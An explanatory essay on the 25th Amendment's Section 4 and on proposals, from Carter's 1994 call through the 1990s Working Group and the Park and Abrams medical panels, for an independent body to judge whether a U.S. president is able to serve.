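# Proposals for an Independent Body to Judge a Leader's Capacity

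## The 25th Amendment and the body Congress never created

The United States has had a written procedure for relieving a president who cannot do the job only since 1967, when the states ratified the 25th Amendment. The problem came up as early as the Constitutional Convention of 1787, when John Dickinson of Delaware asked what was "the extent of the term 'disability'" in the draft clause on presidential succession, and who was "to be the judge of it". Gustafson (2009), in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning*, notes that the delegates postponed the debate at once, and Bellamy (2000), in *Presidential Disability*, found no recorded reply.

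The amendment answers Dickinson's second question, who judges, but leaves the first open. Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not step aside. The vice president and the Cabinet judge whether he is able to serve, and Congress settles the matter if he objects. Section 4 also lets Congress create another body to take the Cabinet's place, but Congress has never done so. Former president Jimmy Carter, a Working Group on Presidential Disability in the 1990s, the physicians Bert Park and Herbert Abrams, and Representative Jamie Raskin, who last introduced his bill in April 2026, have all proposed ways to bring independent judgment into the procedure. The question of who should judge also applies to leaders outside American politics, from the presidents of other countries to the heads of banks and of the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

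The Congressional Research Service notes that before 1967 the Constitution passed a president's powers to the vice president in a case of "inability" but contained no procedure for determining when a president was unable to serve. Senator Birch Bayh of Indiana, the 25th Amendment's main author, described the consequences in the Senate floor debates of February 1965. James Garfield was disabled for 80 days after an assassin shot him in 1881, while business that only a president could do piled up. Woodrow Wilson was seriously ill for 16 months, and by Bayh's account his wife and his doctor in effect ran the government.

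### How Section 4 works

A president who knows he will be out of action, such as during an operation under anaesthetic, can hand over his powers under Section 3 and take them back by letter when he recovers. Section 4 covers a president who is unable to serve but does not hand over his powers.

Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of "the principal officers of the executive departments" can declare in writing that the president "is unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". The principal officers are the heads of the 15 departments, so eight of them must agree. Ambassadors and advisers who hold Cabinet rank by custom have no vote. The declaration goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides in the vice president's absence. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president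 and exercises the president's powers, though the president remains in office. This first step requires no vote in Congress and no medical certificate.

The president can respond at any time by declaring that no inability exists. He then resumes his powers unless the vice president and a majority of the same officers send a second declaration within four days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president arguably must wait out the four days before returning. Bayh explained in the *Senate Floor Debates* of 30 June 1965 that four days was a compromise between the Senate's proposed seven and the House's two.

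If the second declaration arrives in time, the dispute goes to Congress, and the vice president stays on as acting president while it deliberates. If Congress is not in session, it must assemble within 48 hours. It has 21 days to decide, counted from when it receives the second declaration or, if it was out of session, from when it was required to assemble. The longest wait at this stage is 23 days. The House had proposed a limit of 10 days, but Bayh and his fellow negotiators thought that was too short if a president fell ill in wartime with something hard to diagnose. The vice president continues as acting president only if two-thirds of each house find the president unable to serve. Otherwise, including when Congress fails to vote before the deadline, the president regains his powers.

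This last rule matters more to anyone designing a panel than all the deadlines. If a president objects, one third plus one of the members voting in either house can overturn the finding against him. With every seat filled and every member voting, that means 146 of 435 representatives or 34 of 100 senators. Bayh told the Senate that if one house voted and fell short, the president would return at once, even if the other house had not used up the 21 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 5* (2024) observes that this bar is higher than the one for removing a president through impeachment, since a simple majority of the House is enough to impeach. So a panel could be unanimous, have the vice president's support, and still lose to 34 senators from the president's own party. Even if the panel won, the president could declare himself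 recovered again, any number of times.

The vice president has a different kind of veto. The Cabinet, or any body in its place, can vote for a declaration or petition him to act, but nothing happens until he joins them. The negotiators of 1965 reworded the text to make this clear. According to Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), an article by members of a Yale Law School clinic, no vice president has ever invoked Section 4, even while Ronald Reagan was in surgery for a gunshot wound in 1981.

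### The "other body" clause

Wherever Section 4 calls for a majority of the department heads, it also allows a majority "of such other body as Congress may by law provide". The drafters preferred the Cabinet for the time being. Its members see the president often and belong to his branch of government, and supporters thought the public would trust them. But the president appoints them and can dismiss them.

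Senator Robert Kennedy of New York gave the example of Secretary of State Robert Lansing, who called the Cabinet together after Wilson fell ill in 1919 to keep business going. The Cabinet met about 25 times over some four months. Wilson then accused Lansing of usurping presidential powers, and Lansing resigned at his request. Kennedy told the Senate that the clause was there because some people doubted whether the Cabinet could judge a president's capacity, and he urged Congress to keep studying whether a better body existed.

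Bayh explained the clause most plainly at the 1965 hearings, in an exchange that Abrams reprints in *Can the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Deal with a Disabled President?* (1999). Bayh said that there had been many rival proposals and that the Cabinet seemed the best choice as of 1964 and 1965. If history proved that wrong, Congress could choose another body by statute "without going through the rigamarole of another constitutional amendment procedure". When Martin Taylor asked whether this meant a later act of Congress that would "scrap this machinery", Bayh said yes.

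Congress has wide latitude over who would sit on such a body. John Feerick, the amendment's leading historian, lists options raised in the debates: Congress could name itself, enlarge or shrink the Cabinet, or mix legislators with distinguished public figures. Others have suggested Supreme Court justices, doctors or the surgeon general. The main obstacle is the phrase "by law", which requires an ordinary statute that the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, the same majority that Section 4 requires at the end of a contested case. A president in good health has little reason to sign a bill that makes it easier to take away his powers. Waiting for a crisis would not help either, because the Congressional Research Service calculates that Congress would have at most 21 days to pass the law once a case was under way.

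Whether a new body would replace the Cabinet is less clear than Bayh's "Yes" suggests. On the first reading, which is the usual view today, it would. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) describes a review body that "would displace the Cabinet's default role", and the Yale article in Just Security also describes the body as replacing the Cabinet.

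Under the second reading, the new body would be an additional route, and the Cabinet would keep its power. In the *Senate Floor Debates* of 6 July 1965, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee argued that the text had this meaning, and he objected to it. The version that the Senate had passed in February referred to a majority of the principal officers "or such other body". Negotiators for the two houses then inserted the words "either" and "of", which the House side called a minor clarification. Gore understood that the change was meant to make clear that the vice president would also have to take part if a new body acted. But he thought it created two coequal bodies, because "either" means that each one will do. A vice president who failed with one could then "shop around" and try the other. Gore did not think that statements of intent on the Senate floor could fix this when the wording contradicted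 them.

Senator Jacob Javits of New York replied that a constitutional amendment could not settle every detail, and that Congress could decide in the law creating the new body whether its power was exclusive. This is workable, and a careful bill would include such a provision, but it does not fully answer Gore's point. If the Constitution gives the Cabinet this power, an ordinary statute may not be able to take it away. Gustafson expects the courts to stay out of disputes over Section 4, so this doubt could surface during a crisis, with a vice president and eight department heads disagreeing with the statutory panel.

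The choice of reading determines whether a panel replaces the Cabinet or sits beside it. If it replaces the Cabinet, a deadlocked or hostile panel blocks the only way to start the procedure, and Congress has made the procedure harder to use. If it sits beside the Cabinet, a vice president has two chances to start the procedure. That helps when a president has frightened or fired his department heads, but it also helps a vice president with bad motives. Abrams argued that the law could avoid this choice by defining the "other body" as the Cabinet itself with a medical committee attached. Feerick's list likewise includes combining the Cabinet with other officials.

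### Impairment, inability and the missing doctors

The drafters deliberately left "unable" undefined so that later decision-makers could deal with cases nobody had foreseen, but they did give some indication of what they meant. Bayh at first described inability as an impairment of the president's faculties that left him unable to make or communicate a decision about his own competence. He also stood by an earlier, wider statement, read out by a colleague, that covered capture by an enemy or a breakdown of communications. He ruled out removing a president for an unpopular decision. Representative Richard Poff, who helped to draft the amendment in the House, mainly had in mind a president who is unconscious or paralysed, or one whose mental condition leaves him unable or unwilling to make any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside.

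These examples mix impairment and inability, which later proposals try to keep apart. Impairment is a loss of physical or mental function, and a doctor can assess it by examining the patient. Inability means being unable to do the job, because of an impairment or for some other reason, and judging it requires knowing what the job demands at that moment. (Abrams and many other writers call this "disability.") A kidnapped president, for example, may be healthy but unable to serve. After Dwight Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, the House Judiciary Committee sent a questionnaire to scholars and other experts. One of them observed that pneumonia might leave a president unable to discharge his duties under some conditions and make little difference under others. Bayh made a similar point about a president who is unconscious for 30 minutes, which would not ordinarily count as inability but would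 if missiles were on their way.

How much of the question doctors can answer depends on how one reads "unable". Gustafson takes the narrow view that Section 4 applies only when a president is too impaired to make or communicate a rational decision to step down. The Yale authors set out three theories of inability: a diagnosed condition, a medical condition that others infer from the president's conduct, and inability with no medical link. They favour the second, provided that the officials consult medical experts, and they reject using Section 4 over disputes about policy or law. Under the first theory, a medical report would nearly settle the case. Under the second, someone has to weigh months of public and private behaviour, much of which neurologists have no special authority to judge.

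Congress nonetheless wrote the amendment without hearing from the medical profession. Representative Durward Hall, himself a doctor, complained in 1965 that he could find no statement in the hearings from any White House physician, surgeon general or outside medical body, and wondered whether someone had excluded them "purposely". Poff and another colleague assured him that the Cabinet would surely consult the best doctors available. The Senate committee's report made the same assumption, but nothing in the amendment ensures it. Section 4 gives the vice president and Cabinet no right to have the president examined or to see the president's medical records. The doctor best placed to inform them is the White House physician, whom the president can dismiss. Twenty years later Bayh said of the missing witnesses, "We might have been in error there."

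James MacGregor Burns, a historian of the presidency, told the Senate's 1964 hearings that without clear medical advice the Cabinet "could not be sure of even the facts in the case". He proposed a presidential commission that would appoint a panel of physicians to report those facts. He wanted someone disinterested to choose the doctors, because politicians might pick whichever physician was most expedient.

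Burns's physicians would have formed an advisory panel, which reports to those who decide but has no vote. A deciding panel's finding has legal effect, either alone or with another official's agreement. Any "other body" under Section 4 would be a deciding panel, since its majority and the vice president could together transfer the powers of the presidency. Creating one requires a statute under the "other body" clause and raises the question of what happens to the Cabinet's role. It also draws the objection, recorded by the Congressional Research Service, that people outside the executive branch should not judge its head. An advisory panel avoids most of these problems because the vice president and Cabinet keep their votes. For the same reason, it does nothing about a Cabinet that has the medical facts but is too loyal or too frightened to act on them.

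## Jimmy Carter's proposal and the 1990s Working Group on Presidential Disability

In a 1994 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), former president Jimmy Carter proposed that a nonpartisan group of medical experts, none of them involved in the president's care, help to determine whether a president was incapacitated. James MacGregor Burns had asked the Senate for a similar panel of disinterested physicians thirty years earlier. Carter based his case partly on how often presidents fall ill. Bellamy gives his figures for the 18 men who held the office in the twentieth century: four died in office, nine had heart disease, five had serious high blood pressure, four had strokes and six had major surgery.

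JAMA printed Carter's article a few pages after two others on the same subject. In one, two of Ronald Reagan's surgeons described the 1981 attempt on his life and his recovery. In the other, the historian Arthur Link and the neurologist James Toole criticised how the 25th Amendment had worked in practice. Link and Toole also convened the Working Group on Presidential Disability, which met until 1996 and took up the question Carter had raised.

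The Los Angeles Times supported Carter's idea early on. In *Let's Not Wait for a Constitutional Crisis* (1995), it urged the new Congress to put the idea high on its agenda, and it thought the "other body" clause made a constitutional amendment unnecessary. On that reading, Carter's doctors would decide whether a president was incapacitated, but doctors who only "help" to determine incapacity could just as well be advisers. At the end of the decade, supporters of medical panels were still arguing over whether a panel should decide or advise.

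### Why Carter distrusted the White House physician

Carter had personal reasons for not relying on a president's own doctor to report his condition. His White House physician, Admiral William Lukash, was also his tennis partner, cross-country skiing companion and fellow fly fisherman. Because they had been so close, Carter seriously doubted that a White House physician would report a stroke or a change in mental state without the president's full consent. As Abrams recounts, he thought the physician was no more likely to do so than the president's wife or staff. Carter also believed that if Reagan had developed Alzheimer's disease while in office, there would have been a strong inclination to hide it.

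The physician may be the president's friend, and also depends on him for the job. Bill Clinton, for example, dismissed Burton Lee, who had served George H. W. Bush. Most White House physicians have also held military rank during their service, so a president who tells them to keep a diagnosis secret is giving an order as their commander-in-chief.

Even a brave doctor with no fear for his job would face the hardest part of the conflict. Abrams quotes the American College of Physicians' rule that when conflicts arise, the patient's welfare "must at all times be paramount". A doctor may believe that publicity would make his patient worse, and the president may regard secrecy as part of his welfare. A physician who keeps quiet may therefore be following the ordinary ethics of his profession.

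Lukash's behaviour under an earlier president fits this account. According to a White House memorandum held by the Reagan Library, Gerald Ford became in January 1976 the first sitting president to release all the details of a routine physical examination. Ford wanted the results published, but Lukash objected, reportedly because he feared that disclosure would harm the confidential relationship between doctor and patient. If a doctor defends confidentiality even when his patient wants disclosure, it is hard to expect him to break it when a president insists on silence.

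A president's physician may also lack the relevant expertise. Abrams notes that Woodrow Wilson's physician had two years of medical school and had trained as a gynaecologist. Franklin Roosevelt's was an ear, nose and throat specialist. Neither was clearly qualified to judge how a stroke or failing circulation affects a president's thinking.

Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel, disagreed with Carter and thought the vice president and Cabinet could rely on the White House physician. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who studied the presidency, also saw no better source of an unbiased view. Birch Bayh found it hard to imagine a personal physician who would not feel protective of the president, and he did not want that doctor to make the judgment alone. But he also believed the physician could advise the vice president and Cabinet quickly. He suggested that Congress make sure the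 physician promptly told the chief of staff and the vice president of any doubt about the president's ability to perform. This would address the physician's duty of silence, though the physician would still have to decide when a doubt was serious enough to report.

The best-known example supporting Carter's position is Cary Grayson, who helped conceal Wilson's stroke in 1919 and dissuaded him from stepping down. The political scientist Robert Gilbert considers that example out of date. In *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and the Establishment of Medical Impairment Panels* (2017), he argues that doctors have behaved differently since 1967, when the amendment gave them a lawful procedure to recommend. His main evidence comes from Reagan's presidency.

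### Reagan in 1981 and 1985

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel in March 1981. The president spent three hours in surgery and more than five under anaesthetic, and for days afterwards he suffered from exhaustion and pneumonia. Nobody used Section 3 or Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. The Cabinet and senior staff gathered at the White House, where the attorney general explained the amendment. According to Bellamy, one of the president's assistants quickly decided that the subject was inappropriate, and the others agreed. Abrams points out that White House staff have no constitutional authority to make that decision. Vice President Bush deferred to them, possibly because he feared looking hungry for power.

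Everyone in the room knew that a surgeon was operating on the president, so a lack of medical information does not explain this failure. A panel of outside doctors could only have told the Cabinet what it already knew. Feerick concluded that the amendment had not worked as intended in 1981 or 1985, but he blamed political considerations and saw no basic weakness in the text. Abrams replied that such considerations will arise whenever a president may be disabled, so a procedure that fails because of them has a weakness.

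The days after the operation are a better argument for independent doctors, because the witnesses disagree about them. Reagan's surgeons wrote in JAMA that his mind was "unusually clear given his injuries". They found him already taking part in government business when they visited about three weeks after the shooting, and six weeks later they judged him fully recovered. In a book on the shooting, Abrams describes hospital staff who were surprised to see the president watching cartoons when live coverage of a political crisis in Poland was available and Russian troops were massing at the frontier. Neither account settles whether he could have handled an emergency that week, and nobody independent examined him to find out. The surgeons were judging a patient they had saved, and the cartoons may show only that an injured man wanted a rest.

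When Reagan had surgery for colon cancer in 1985, he handed over his powers. He wrote that he was not invoking Section 3, but that Bush would stand in for him until he had recovered sufficiently. That evening, about nine hours later, he signed a second letter taking his powers back while still heavily medicated with painkillers. Writers disagree on whether this was a use of the amendment. Gilbert counts it as the first of three uses of Section 3, while the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2018) treats it as an informal use.

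The second letter exposed a gap in Section 3, which lets the president alone judge whether he has recovered. If the vice president thinks the president is still confused, his only recourse is Section 4. In *Presidency*, an article written during George W. Bush's presidency, the Wake Forest University historian J. Howell Smith points to the rules for ordinary patients. Hospitals send people home from outpatient surgery with someone to look after them, since older patients in particular can be slow to clear an anaesthetic. Smith remarks that Reagan's ability to sign his name in the recovery room did not show that he was capable of "considered judgment".

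The early return may have had serious consequences. Gilbert writes that Reagan, while recuperating in hospital, appears to have given final approval to the sale of arms to Iran, which became the worst scandal of his presidency. Smith thinks Reagan may have been truthful when he testified that he could not remember signing the authorisation. It is plausible that he signed it because of the drugs, but neither writer can prove it. Presidents in good health have also approved bad policies.

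Gilbert's case for the White House physicians rests on the views of Daniel Ruge and John Hutton. Ruge, the physician in 1981, was convinced that Reagan should invoke the amendment after the shooting, but the president's political aides decided otherwise. Hutton, physician in the second term, thought it absurd for Reagan to resume his powers nine hours after major surgery. On this evidence, the doctors judged correctly and others ignored them, which is a different failure from the one Carter feared.

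Hutton's opinion is limited evidence because he gave it in a 2004 interview, almost two decades after the operation, when he risked nothing by being candid. Carter's concern was whether a doctor would take such an opinion to the vice president at the time, against the president's wishes, which is much harder than believing that a patient should step aside. Still, the Reagan cases pointed reformers towards two different remedies. One was to give the Cabinet outside doctors in case the president's physician hides what he knows, and the other was to give the physician more authority inside the White House in case the staff overrule him.

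### The Working Group and its questions

An earlier private commission, which spent two years on the 25th Amendment, advised future presidents to be ready to transfer power in medical situations like those Reagan had faced. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Plan for Shifting of Power in Presidential Incapacity*, one of its chief recommendations was that each president-elect and his staff write a plan for medical emergencies between the election and the inauguration.

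The Carter Center in Atlanta and Wake Forest's Bowman Gray School of Medicine sponsored the Working Group on Presidential Disability, which began work in 1994. Fontanarosa (1995) announced the group in JAMA in *New multidisciplinary working group focuses on presidential disability*. Its members included neurologists, psychiatrists, historians, political scientists, lawyers and journalists. They met at the Carter Center, then at Wake Forest University in North Carolina, and finally at the White House Center in Washington in 1996. Carter and Ford advised them, Bayh contributed as the amendment's author, and past and serving White House physicians explained how their job worked in practice.

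Link, an authority on Woodrow Wilson, and Toole called the group together partly because the amendment has no provision on medical advice. In their JAMA article, they had written that Section 4's procedures were unlikely to be used "unless the President is comatose or obviously cognitively impaired".

Smith sets out four issues that the amendment left unresolved. On the first, he agrees with the earlier commission that every president should have a contingency plan before taking the oath. He says candidates should settle who will decide whether they are too impaired to serve, and when. Smith does not think this is a job for doctors alone, since the people around a president must know how he wants them to make the decision. If a president writes the plan while in good health, he cannot later complain that rivals invented the rules to remove him. But the plan does not bind him, and a president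 confused enough to need it may discard it.

The second issue is the standard of judgment. Smith doubts that people who become president are normal, and he thinks neurologists would need new models to measure their impairment. Roosevelt in 1944 was exhausted and gravely ill by most medical measures, yet it is far from clear that the country would have been better off without him. Smith also asks whether the quality of the vice president should count. A president with a 60 per cent disability rating might still be a better choice than the vice president. This question shows the difference between impairment and inability, because no doctor can say how a sick president compares with a healthy successor.

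Smith's third issue is the vice president's duty to speak up. Smith asks whether the vice president should tell a sedated president he is not yet ready to resume his duties, and whether to go to Congress or the press if the president's inner circle will not listen. Smith also asks whether George H. W. Bush should have been watching Reagan for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Vice presidents have had little encouragement to do this. Late in Reagan's second term, when the president seemed disengaged, it was his chief of staff who briefly considered invoking Section 4, then dropped the idea.

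The last issue, which Smith calls perhaps the most controversial, is whether Congress should use its power to create another body. He writes that political scientists hesitate to let one branch of government meddle so directly in another. But former presidents can doubt whether a president's Cabinet and friends are the best judges of whether he should give up the office.

### A stronger doctor instead of an independent panel

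The group's 1997 report recommended relying on the president's own doctor for the medical facts and raising the doctor's status. The president would appoint a "Senior Physician" as his personal physician, with a position in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff agencies that serve him directly. This doctor would be responsible for "facilitating the application of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment" and would have a title such as Assistant to the President or Deputy Assistant to the President, or an equivalent military rank.

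Gilbert explains the reasoning. The group included former White House physicians who knew what it was like to have staff ignore their advice. Rank matters in the White House, so a doctor with a senior title would be hard to exclude from discussions about whether the president should step aside. This is a sensible response to 1981, when more powerful men overruled Ruge on the amendment.

It does much less about the conflict of interest illustrated by Lukash and the tennis court. The president still chooses the Senior Physician, can dismiss him, and is his patient. The new title may even make the conflict worse. Bellamy observes that White House staff draw their status from their personal relationship with the president, which is one reason they resist any transfer of power. An Assistant to the President has more to lose from a new acting president than an obscure Navy doctor. The duty to "facilitate"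 the amendment is also weaker than the rule Bayh wanted, which would have required the doctor to inform the vice president.

Carter and Ford both endorsed the group's findings and recommendations. This was a considerable compromise for Carter, who had asked in 1994 for doctors not involved in the president's care to judge the president's capacity. The two ideas are compatible, since a well-placed physician could call in outside experts and Congress could add a panel later.

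Others, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review* in 1995, were less willing to compromise. Bayh wrote that a panel would be poorly equipped to weigh the political side of the decision, while the vice president and Cabinet could see for themselves whether the president was doing his job. The journalist Edwin Yoder thought it "idle to suppose" that anyone would invite medical specialists to override political decision-makers. Abrams and Bert Park argued in the same volume for giving outside doctors a formal role.

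Toole (1998), the group's co-convener, called in *When An American President "Loses It"* for a law requiring public officials to have medical examinations before election and periodically in office, with the results published. He noted that pilots already had to pass such examinations and that drivers had to renew their licences. He also worried that a president whose illness prevented him from recognising his own deficits could obstruct Section 4. He thought only a specially trained physician could detect and assess a neurological or psychiatric disease. He conceded that reform had stalled, partly because it went against the tradition of medical confidentiality.

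The argument also continued in JAMA, which published a letter by Lee (1995), *Presidential disability and the twenty-fifth amendment*, and an author's reply in the same September issue. Lee, the physician whom Clinton had dismissed, firmly opposed what he called "committee medicine". Abrams quotes his claim that it always produces the "lowest common denominator" in medical decisions, and that expert clinicians do not work this way. Lee also trusted the press to expose any serious illness, since reporters find out almost everything and do not believe a lie for long. The record of the twentieth century casts doubt on this. Abrams counts six presidents, from Wilson to Reagan, whose illnesses the White House hid or played down despite a free press, though the press was more deferential in Wilson's day than in Lee's.

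### What the White House and Congress did

The first test came in March 1997, when Clinton fell in Florida and badly injured a tendon in his leg. His physician, Connie Mariano, had told Bruce Lindsey, a close Clinton adviser, that Section 3 should apply if the operation required a general anaesthetic. The surgeons used a spinal anaesthetic, which left Clinton conscious and his thinking unaffected, so she did not recommend a transfer. This was roughly what the Working Group hoped a White House physician would do. It was also an easy case, because the surgery was planned and Clinton showed no sign of wanting to hide anything.

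The Clinton Library's *25th Amendment* page lists administration records that include a contingency plan for the president's death or disability and papers on the Working Group. Clinton also issued a directive in 1998 on keeping constitutional government running in an emergency. It remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers a sick president.

Candidates did not routinely plan for incapacity. Early in the 2000 campaign Bill Bradley, a former senator seeking the Democratic nomination, disclosed that he had an irregular heartbeat. Doctors had treated it three times with a procedure that requires brief sedation. When a *New York Times* medical correspondent asked what he would do as president if he needed it again, Bradley replied, "Interesting, I do not know. I had not thought of that." He then said the Twenty-fifth Amendment sounded reasonable and he could decide later.

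Bradley would have had a precedent. In 1991 George H. W. Bush, who also had an irregular heartbeat, announced that Vice President Dan Quayle would become acting president if Bush needed surgery. Drugs worked, so he did not need it. His son George W. Bush formally invoked Section 3 before colonoscopies under anaesthetic in 2002 and 2007. Those transfers suggest that a president who expects to recover within hours no longer fears the amendment as Reagan's advisers did.

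Congress left the "other body" clause alone. Kao (2000), in *Health and Mental Competency of Presidents*, described a continuing disagreement between those who thought the White House physician was best placed to judge and the many who wanted an independent panel. More recently, Executive Functions' *The Problem with the 25th Amendment* again urged Congress to establish a standing body to take the Cabinet's place. The rule that troubled Hutton in 1985 has not changed either. George W. Bush decided for himself that he was fit to take back the presidency when he woke from his procedures.

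## A medical panel that decides or one that advises: Bert Park and Herbert Abrams

Jimmy Carter wanted outside doctors to help judge a president's capacity, but the Working Group only proposed giving the president's own doctor a better title. Two physicians in that debate kept arguing for an independent panel and worked out its membership and duties. Bert Park, a neurosurgeon from Missouri, at first proposed a commission that would serve as the "other body" under Section 4. Herbert Abrams, a professor of radiology at Stanford University, borrowed heavily from Park but designed an advisory panel.

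### Park's disability commission

In *Presidential Disability: Past Experiences and Future Implications*, Park (1988) counted at least four occasions in the previous hundred years when illness had paralysed the presidency. He proposed a Presidential Disability Commission, originally based on the "other body" clause. In the version from Park's 1993 book, which Gilbert quotes, physicians skilled in assessing disability would fill at least some of the seats, the two political sides would have equal numbers, and the members would be in place before the next administration began. The commission would check the president's health every year and report to the vice president.

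Under Park's method, doctors would examine the president, run diagnostic tests, and determine which bodily functions were impaired and how badly. They or other doctors would then compare the results with the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, a manual for rating lasting injuries and illnesses. The last step would be to combine the findings into a single percentage for the impairment of the "whole person". For the brain, the manual covers disturbances in language, abstract thought and emotion, as well as neurological deficits that come and go.

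Park applied the method to Franklin Roosevelt, and told the Working Group in 1995 that Roosevelt would have rated between 20 and 45 per cent impaired by 1945. Roosevelt had heart failure, lung disease and periods of anaemia, all of which may affect the brain. Park doubted that anyone would knowingly choose a president who had lost almost half his former powers. Gilbert replies that the range is too wide to mean much, and that illnesses that "may" harm the brain did not necessarily harm Roosevelt's. He points to a clear-headed memorandum on Indochina from January 1944 and a forceful cable that Roosevelt sent to Stalin days before he died. These are weak evidence, because aides often draft what presidents sign. But Gilbert's main complaint is fair, since Park gave no examples of bad decisions that the impairment had caused. A figure of 45 per cent describes the patient's health, and there is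 no table for working out from it which duties he cannot perform.

Park's plan also had a legal problem, because it placed an advisory panel under a clause that creates a deciding one. He wrote that Section 4 let Congress substitute another body "to assist" in deciding whether a president was disabled. The clause gives that body a vote, but Park wrote in 1993 that his commission would have no power to start proceedings against a president or to depose him.

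If the "other body" replaces the Cabinet, as Feerick maintained, Park's commission would be the vice president's only partner in any declaration, and its doctors would have to vote on inability. In a commission of eight divided equally between the parties, a declaration would need five signatures, so at least one member from the president's side would have to agree. This would protect a healthy president from a partisan attack, but four loyal members could also block a declaration against a sick one.

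By 1995 Park had modified the plan, and Abrams agreed with much of the new version. Abrams explained that he departed from the original to avoid the controversy over whether a commission must replace the Cabinet, and Park probably had the same reason. Abrams also credits Park's 1995 article with two arguments for a standing panel over specialists whom the White House physician calls in when needed. Newcomers would have no record of the president's normal condition and could miss subtle changes. They would also need time to learn his medical history, but the vice president and Cabinet have only four days to respond when a president declares himself recovered.

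### Abrams's committee of six

Abrams first published his plan in 1995 and defended it in full in 1999. His Medical Advisory Committee would consist of two internists, two neurologists, a psychiatrist and a surgeon. He gave half the seats to specialists in the brain and mind because he considered clear thinking essential to a president's leadership. The committee would be able to consult other specialists.

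The Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, would recommend two people for each seat. The surgeon general, the federal government's leading public health doctor, would choose between them, and the secretary of Health and Human Services would approve the committee's make-up. Abrams wanted "a reasonable mix" of Democrats and Republicans. Members would serve for six years, and the president could not dismiss them at will. The first six would draw lots for terms of one to six years, so that one seat would open each year while five experienced members remained.

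Every year the committee would join the president's physician in examining him at a military hospital, and it would give a summary of the important findings to the president, the vice president and the public. It would also meet urgently if the president's physician or the vice president reported that the president's condition needed review. It would then tell the president and vice president whether the president was impaired enough for them to consider the 25th Amendment, and publish any significant findings afterwards. Abrams expected the members to prepare plans for likely emergencies and to reach Washington within a few hours. Until they arrived, the vice president would rely on the president's physician or on local specialists.

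Congress could create the committee by statute or endorse it in a resolution, though Abrams conceded that a resolution would lack the full force of a statute. A president cannot veto a concurrent resolution, but it is hard to see how one could oblige a president to undergo an examination. Abrams relied on political pressure for that, since a president who had run for office knowing about the committee and then refused to see it would immediately invite accusations of a cover-up.

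The method of appointment leaves the committee open to presidential influence, because the surgeon general and the health secretary both owe their jobs to the president. Gilbert predicts that presidents would start choosing health secretaries mainly for their loyalty. The Institute's shortlist limits this influence, because the surgeon general could pick only people the Institute had recommended. The staggered terms help less, because with one vacancy a year, a president's surgeon general would fill four of the six seats during a first term and the other two by the middle of a second. A president whose health declined late in his time in office would face doctors his own administration had chosen. Abrams also left "reasonable mix" undefined, and Gilbert asks whether four members from one party and two from the other would qualify. Since the committee has no legal power over anyone, Congress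 could probably remove much of the problem by letting the Institute choose the members itself.

A more serious weakness is that the president's physician has to decide when to call the committee. Abrams himself called the physician "the weakest link" in the plan, because he has the conflict of interest that worried Carter. Abrams answered that the annual examination would expose any chronic illness the physician had hidden, so a doctor who cared about his reputation would not wait. This works for a lasting illness, but less well for one that begins a month after the examination, when the physician could keep quiet for most of a year, or for one that passes before the next one. The vice president could also call the committee, but vice presidents fear looking ambitious. Abrams hoped that they would be more willing to investigate if an independent committee already existed.

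Another remedy is to give officials a way to report concerns about a president's capacity. Cholden-Brown, De Wolff and colleagues, law students at the time, recommended this in a report for a Fordham Law School clinic in 2018–19. If such reports went to Abrams's committee, one loyal doctor could no longer keep it from meeting, but an official with a grudge could prompt it to meet.

### Whether doctors should judge at all

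Critics of medical panels often argue that inability is a political question. Clinton Rossiter, a scholar of the presidency, warned in 1960 against creating "a monstrosity" to decide doubtful cases and thought physicians should have no say. Yoder mocked the idea as a "sanhedrin of doctors", after the high court of ancient Judaea. Abrams replied that his committee would report on impairment and leave the vice president and Cabinet to judge inability.

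Legally, this answers the objection. It also fits the view of most of the experts whom the House questioned after Eisenhower's heart attack, who, Bellamy recounts, agreed that inability need not have a medical cause. But Abrams did not keep strictly to his own distinction. His committee would report whether there was "a state of impairment requiring consideration of invocation" of the amendment. Six eminent doctors who announced that would be giving something close to political advice, and the vice president would find it hard to ignore them. They would do better to report only which mental functions had declined and by how much. The objection still applies fully to Park's original commission, because doctors with a vote under Section 4 would be judging inability itself.

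The political scientist Katy Harriger argued that officials who answer to voters should make the decision, and that a committee of medical experts does not answer to them. Abrams called the argument spurious because, under his plan, the vice president and Cabinet would still decide. He is right, but the objection does apply to a commission that replaces the Cabinet. However, voters do not elect the Cabinet either, and the vice president, whom they do elect, would still have to agree.

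Birch Bayh worried that the doctors would disagree, and that a four-to-three vote on the president's health would not reassure the public. Abrams found this a remarkable argument from the main author of Section 4, since the Cabinet might also divide by a single vote. He added that the Supreme Court often decides by five to four without destabilizing the country, and that hospital specialists meet every day and nearly always agree on a diagnosis.

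Gilbert answers that close rulings do enrage people, and cites the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate campaign spending, which Barack Obama denounced in front of several of the justices. He also recalls a 1987 court hearing on whether John Hinckley, who shot Ronald Reagan, could leave his psychiatric hospital for unsupervised visits to his family. One psychiatrist testified that Hinckley was no longer dangerous, and the court then learned that Hinckley's father was paying the psychiatrist. Other psychiatrists thought Hinckley was still dangerous and revealed that he had been writing to a serial killer.

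The Hinckley hearing is a poor comparison, because no party to the dispute would be paying the members of Abrams's committee. Gilbert's argument about Congress is more convincing. If the committee's Republicans found a Democratic president ill and its Democrats found him well, every member of Congress could choose a respectable medical opinion to match his party. Since Section 4 requires two-thirds of both houses, a divided report would probably be enough to leave the president in power. Doctors are also most likely to disagree about psychiatric and mild cases, where the vice president most needs their help.

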